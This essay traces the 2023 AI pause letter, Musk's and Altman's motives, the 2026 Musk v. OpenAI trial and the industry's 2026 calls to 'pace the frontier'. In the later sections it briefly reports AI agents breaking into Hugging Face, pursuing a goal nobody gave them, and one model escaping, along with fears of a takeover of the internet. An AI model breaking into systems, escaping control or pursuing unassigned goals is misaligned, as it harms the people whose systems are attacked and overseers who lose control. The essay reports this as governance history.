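No one outside OpenAI could check whether it was training GPT-5. Altman could be punished for lying under oath to the Senate, but the oath did not let an inspector see what OpenAI's chips were running. FLI had not proposed a method of checking either, so OpenAI had no agreed procedure for proving its compliance. Outsiders now know about the start of the large training runs only from OpenAI's announcements, remarks by its staff, and unnamed people who talked to a newspaper.

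OpenAI appears to have spent at least part of the six months preparing for its next big training run rather than writing the shared safety rules that FLI wanted. Outsiders would have had trouble telling the two apart, since neither involves training a giant model. But a company that spends the time preparing can start training as soon as the chips arrive, with or without new rules.

The pause was supposed to include every major developer, but OpenAI could speak only for itself. Google was building Gemini, which it intended to use in many of its products. On the day of the Senate hearing, The Decoder inferred from Altman's timetable that Google should have its most powerful system yet before the end of the year, while OpenAI would not start training GPT-5 for at least six months.

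## Motives, competition and the slowdown both men backed in 2026

Musk already had his own AI company when he signed the pause letter, and it would soon compete with OpenAI. Altman, whose company was ahead of its competitors, also had a stake in which companies paused and when. Critics have questioned both men's motives ever since.

### Why Musk signed

Musk had been warning about AI for years. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon", and in 2017 he urged US state governors to regulate it before something went wrong. FLI, not Musk, drafted the letter, but he had paid for much of the organisation's work. He gave it $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, and Reuters reported in March 2023 that the Musk Foundation was still one of its main funders.

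As the letter spread, Musk wrote on Twitter, "Leading AGI developers will not heed this warning, but at least it was said." If he meant that, he can hardly have been counting on the letter to stop OpenAI while he caught up, and he was asking for a pause he thought he would never have to observe himself.

A Nevada filing shows that Musk's own AI company, X.AI Corp., was incorporated on 9 March 2023, almost three weeks before the letter came out. By 18 April, Musk had reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia chips to build a large language model, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023). He had also told the television host Tucker Carlson about "TruthGPT", his planned rival to ChatGPT, which he considered "politically correct". He announced xAI publicly on 12 July, less than four months into the six-month pause he had asked for, and the company released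 its chatbot, Grok, in November.

None of this broke the terms of the letter. The pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a company with no model could have worked for a long time before reaching that limit. A pause would therefore have suited Musk by holding back the leaders while leaving him free to build. The Future of Life Institute thought any such advantage would be small, arguing in its FAQ that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". xAI's first results support this, since Grok was still behind GPT-4 by the company's own test scores when it came out.

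James Grimmelmann, a professor of digital and information law at Cornell, made a different charge of bad faith. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt*, he called Musk's signature "deeply hypocritical" because Tesla had fought so hard against accountability for the "defective AI in its self-driving cars". Grimmelmann said a pause was a good idea, but he criticized the letter as vague and said it did not take the regulatory problems seriously.

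### What came out at the trial

Musk later sued OpenAI, accusing its leaders of turning a charity into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), covering the trial live for The Verge, reported that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk during cross-examination why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the pause letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed too.

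That answer did not explain the silence. Lopatto and Robertson say Musk signed the letter shortly before xAI was incorporated. If the Nevada date is right, xAI already existed when he signed, which makes Savitt's question harder to answer.

Other evidence at the trial concerned Musk's break with OpenAI. In a 2016 email to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, he worried that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, partly because the "sense of urgency is not as high". On the stand he called this speculation. He also acknowledged that his plan for a for-profit OpenAI would have given him sole power over its decisions at first, though he said new investors would soon have diluted it. He had spoken of giving up to $1 billion but gave $38 million. He said he stopped because he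 lost faith in the mission.

In 2016, Musk, who would later ask the leading lab to pause, worried that his own lab was too slow. Someone could sincerely hold both views, since a person who thinks AI is dangerous might want to stop the race and, failing that, to win it. But someone who mainly objected to other people being ahead would behave the same way.

Savitt asked whether Musk's worry that the profit motive undermines safety also applied to xAI, and Musk agreed that it was a problem across the board. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made a similar point to Musk's lawyers when they wanted to introduce testimony about the risk of extinction. She found it "ironic" that Musk, despite these risks, was creating a company "in the exact same space" (Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues, 2026), and she refused to allow the testimony.

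PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reported that OpenAI had argued Musk brought the suit to undercut its growth and help xAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman. Its verdict was about OpenAI's conduct, and the jurors did not have to decide whether Musk had signed the letter in good faith.

### Altman's interests

Altman's position looks just as convenient at first. OpenAI had the most capable model on the market, and a pause at GPT-4's level would have let competitors approach that level while OpenAI stood still. The licences he proposed to the Senate a month later could have protected OpenAI too, since an established company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a new one. He told the senators that he held no equity in OpenAI, but a chief executive has other reasons to want his company to stay ahead.

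Altman's interests are less clear than they first appear. OpenAI was not going to start its next very large training run for about a year, while Google was already building Gemini. A pause that Google observed would have done OpenAI little harm and might have extended its lead. Altman may have feared that six months would turn into twelve, or that Google would not stop. He may also simply have believed what he said, that the letter put the pause in the wrong place.

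Musk would have gained from a pause as a latecomer, and Altman could have gained from one as the leader. Accusations of self-interest fit almost anyone in the debate, so they are little help in judging who is right. Motives also don't affect whether training compute is a good measure of danger or whether six months is long enough to write safety rules. Many of the signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had no rival chatbot to sell.

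Motive matters when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Outsiders could examine Altman's argument about technical nuance themselves, but they had to trust him that GPT-5 was not in training. They would also have had to trust Musk if he had promised to keep xAI below the limit. The more the companies stand to gain, the more an agreement between them needs outside inspection.

### Why no lab wanted to stop alone

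If two labs at about the same level both pause, neither loses ground. If only one pauses, it may lose customers, researchers and investors to the other, and the less cautious lab still builds the dangerous system. Each lab can therefore prefer a joint pause to a race and still keep going, because it expects the other to do the same.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, raised this problem within a week of the letter's release, telling Reuters in early April 2023 that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the challenges. He said he did not understand who was supposed to stop, or whether every country would agree to. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, also opposed a pause. He argued that the developers who paused would be the ones who already cared about safety, which would leave the field to those who did not. Both men had ties to Microsoft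 and so to OpenAI's success, though their argument holds regardless of those ties.

FLI replied that it believed the labs themselves would like a pause but felt pressure to keep training, and that "a public commitment to a pause by all labs will alleviate that pressure". It added that nobody "wins" by developing a system that may be uncontrollable.

Whether a public commitment is enough depends on what a lab would do if it knew its rivals had stopped. If it would rather stop too, the labs only need to reassure one another, and a joint promise might be enough. But if it would rather use the six months to pull ahead, every lab has a reason to cheat, and the promise needs inspectors and penalties. FLI's remark that nobody wins assumes the labs were in the first situation. That is plausible for a system that everyone expects to be uncontrollable, but much less so for a slightly better chatbot,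 which is what most companies thought they were building in 2023.

FLI wanted governments to step in if the labs could not agree to pause. No government did, and there was no general pause. OpenAI, Google and the other developers carried on, and xAI joined them.

### Altman in 2025

Altman's emphasis had changed by the time he returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Two years earlier, he had proposed a federal agency to license powerful models. References to AI safety, which had come up dozens of times in 2023, were absent in 2025.

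Part of the reason is that senators had called the hearing to discuss winning the race with China. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how close China was, Altman said it was hard to tell how far ahead the United States was, "but I would say not a huge amount of time". Countries face the same competition problem as companies, because if the American lead is small, a slowdown that binds only American labs will soon erase it.

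OpenAI had changed as well. By the summer of 2024, about half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. The company was also expanding Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, and Altman told the senators that "infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it".

### The letter from inside the labs

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

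They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development in case it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) quotes their view that society "may need the option to buy time" and names Altman among the leaders who supported pacing.

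The signatories said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of AI development deliberately. FLI had wanted labs and governments to start building such tools during the pause it proposed in 2023. More than three years later, industry leaders were still calling for that work to begin.

### 12 September 2026

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on the morning of 12 September. He argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

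*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk shared the essay on X about an hour later with the words "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct. Berkowitz adds that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the most famous of them, the 2023 pause letter.

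The plan that they endorsed differs a good deal from the one Musk had signed.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Amodei's plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Keep training, but improve capabilities more slowly |
| Length | At least six months | No fixed period; Amodei hoped to gain a year or two |
| Who acts first | All labs at once | Anthropic alone, then companies in democracies, then other countries |
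| Checking | "Public and verifiable", with no method given | Outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's |
| Government | Impose a moratorium if the labs fail to agree quickly | Require evaluators, support coordination between companies, negotiate with authoritarian states |

The 2026 plan is weaker than the letter because no one has to stop, but it does more to address verification, the letter's largest gap. Evaluators inside a company can see which training runs are under way and report on them, so the public would no longer have to rely on a chief executive's word. Amodei also addressed competition directly, accepting that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. He also accepted that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements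 between rivals.

Amodei distinguished his proposal from the 2023 one, writing that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Altman had told Senator Hawley something similar in 2023, saying he saw no reason to stop yet. Musk was therefore applauding an essay that dismissed the letter he had signed. Amodei's objection is a good one for laboratory research, but it does not cover the laws and inspection bodies that FLI also wanted, which governments could have started on without a dangerous model to study.

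Altman's position had changed less since 2023 than the headlines suggested. He had always preferred outside audits and safety standards to a fixed-length pause, and Amodei was proposing much the same. It had changed more since his 2025 testimony, when he warned against being slowed down at all. Musk's three-word endorsement did not commit xAI to anything, but Altman made a specific promise. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his full post, in which he called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said that "we will do the same".

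### Doubts about the new promises

Critics immediately revived the old suspicions about motives. David Sacks, a technology investor and an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Failing to do so, he wrote, would prove that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape rules in their own favour. Karpf (2026), who opposes Sacks on politics and regulation, agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that an unrestrained race was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. He did not think the industry should be left to police itself.

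Critics suspected Amodei's motives in 2026 because he was ahead, whereas in 2023 they had accused Musk of wanting a pause because he was behind. Musk was still behind in 2026, and had testified in April that xAI was the smallest of the main AI developers and probably would not be the first to build artificial general intelligence.

Grech (2026) recalled in *Dario Is Right* that Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, that Altman had signed a later statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that both had kept building at full speed. He thought Musk gave up just as little with his new endorsement. Trump called the case for pacing a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September. Grech wrote that three days later neither man had said anything in its defence, and he called their silence cowardice.

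The charge fits Musk better than Altman. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, and it suspended work on its most capable models within days of Grech's article, though only after one of them had escaped. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That sacrifice was real but perhaps modest, since the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

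### What Musk's company did next

xAI had joined voluntary safety commitments before, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. On 29 September 2026 the company, by then part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Musk attended the meeting in person, and Greg Brockman represented OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

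The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. So Musk's AI company has accepted the idea of outside checks, which Grimmelmann had accused Tesla of resisting. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and mentions future laws only vaguely. Basu sums it up as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Sacks was satisfied with it, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

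In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would make evaluators compulsory and set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".
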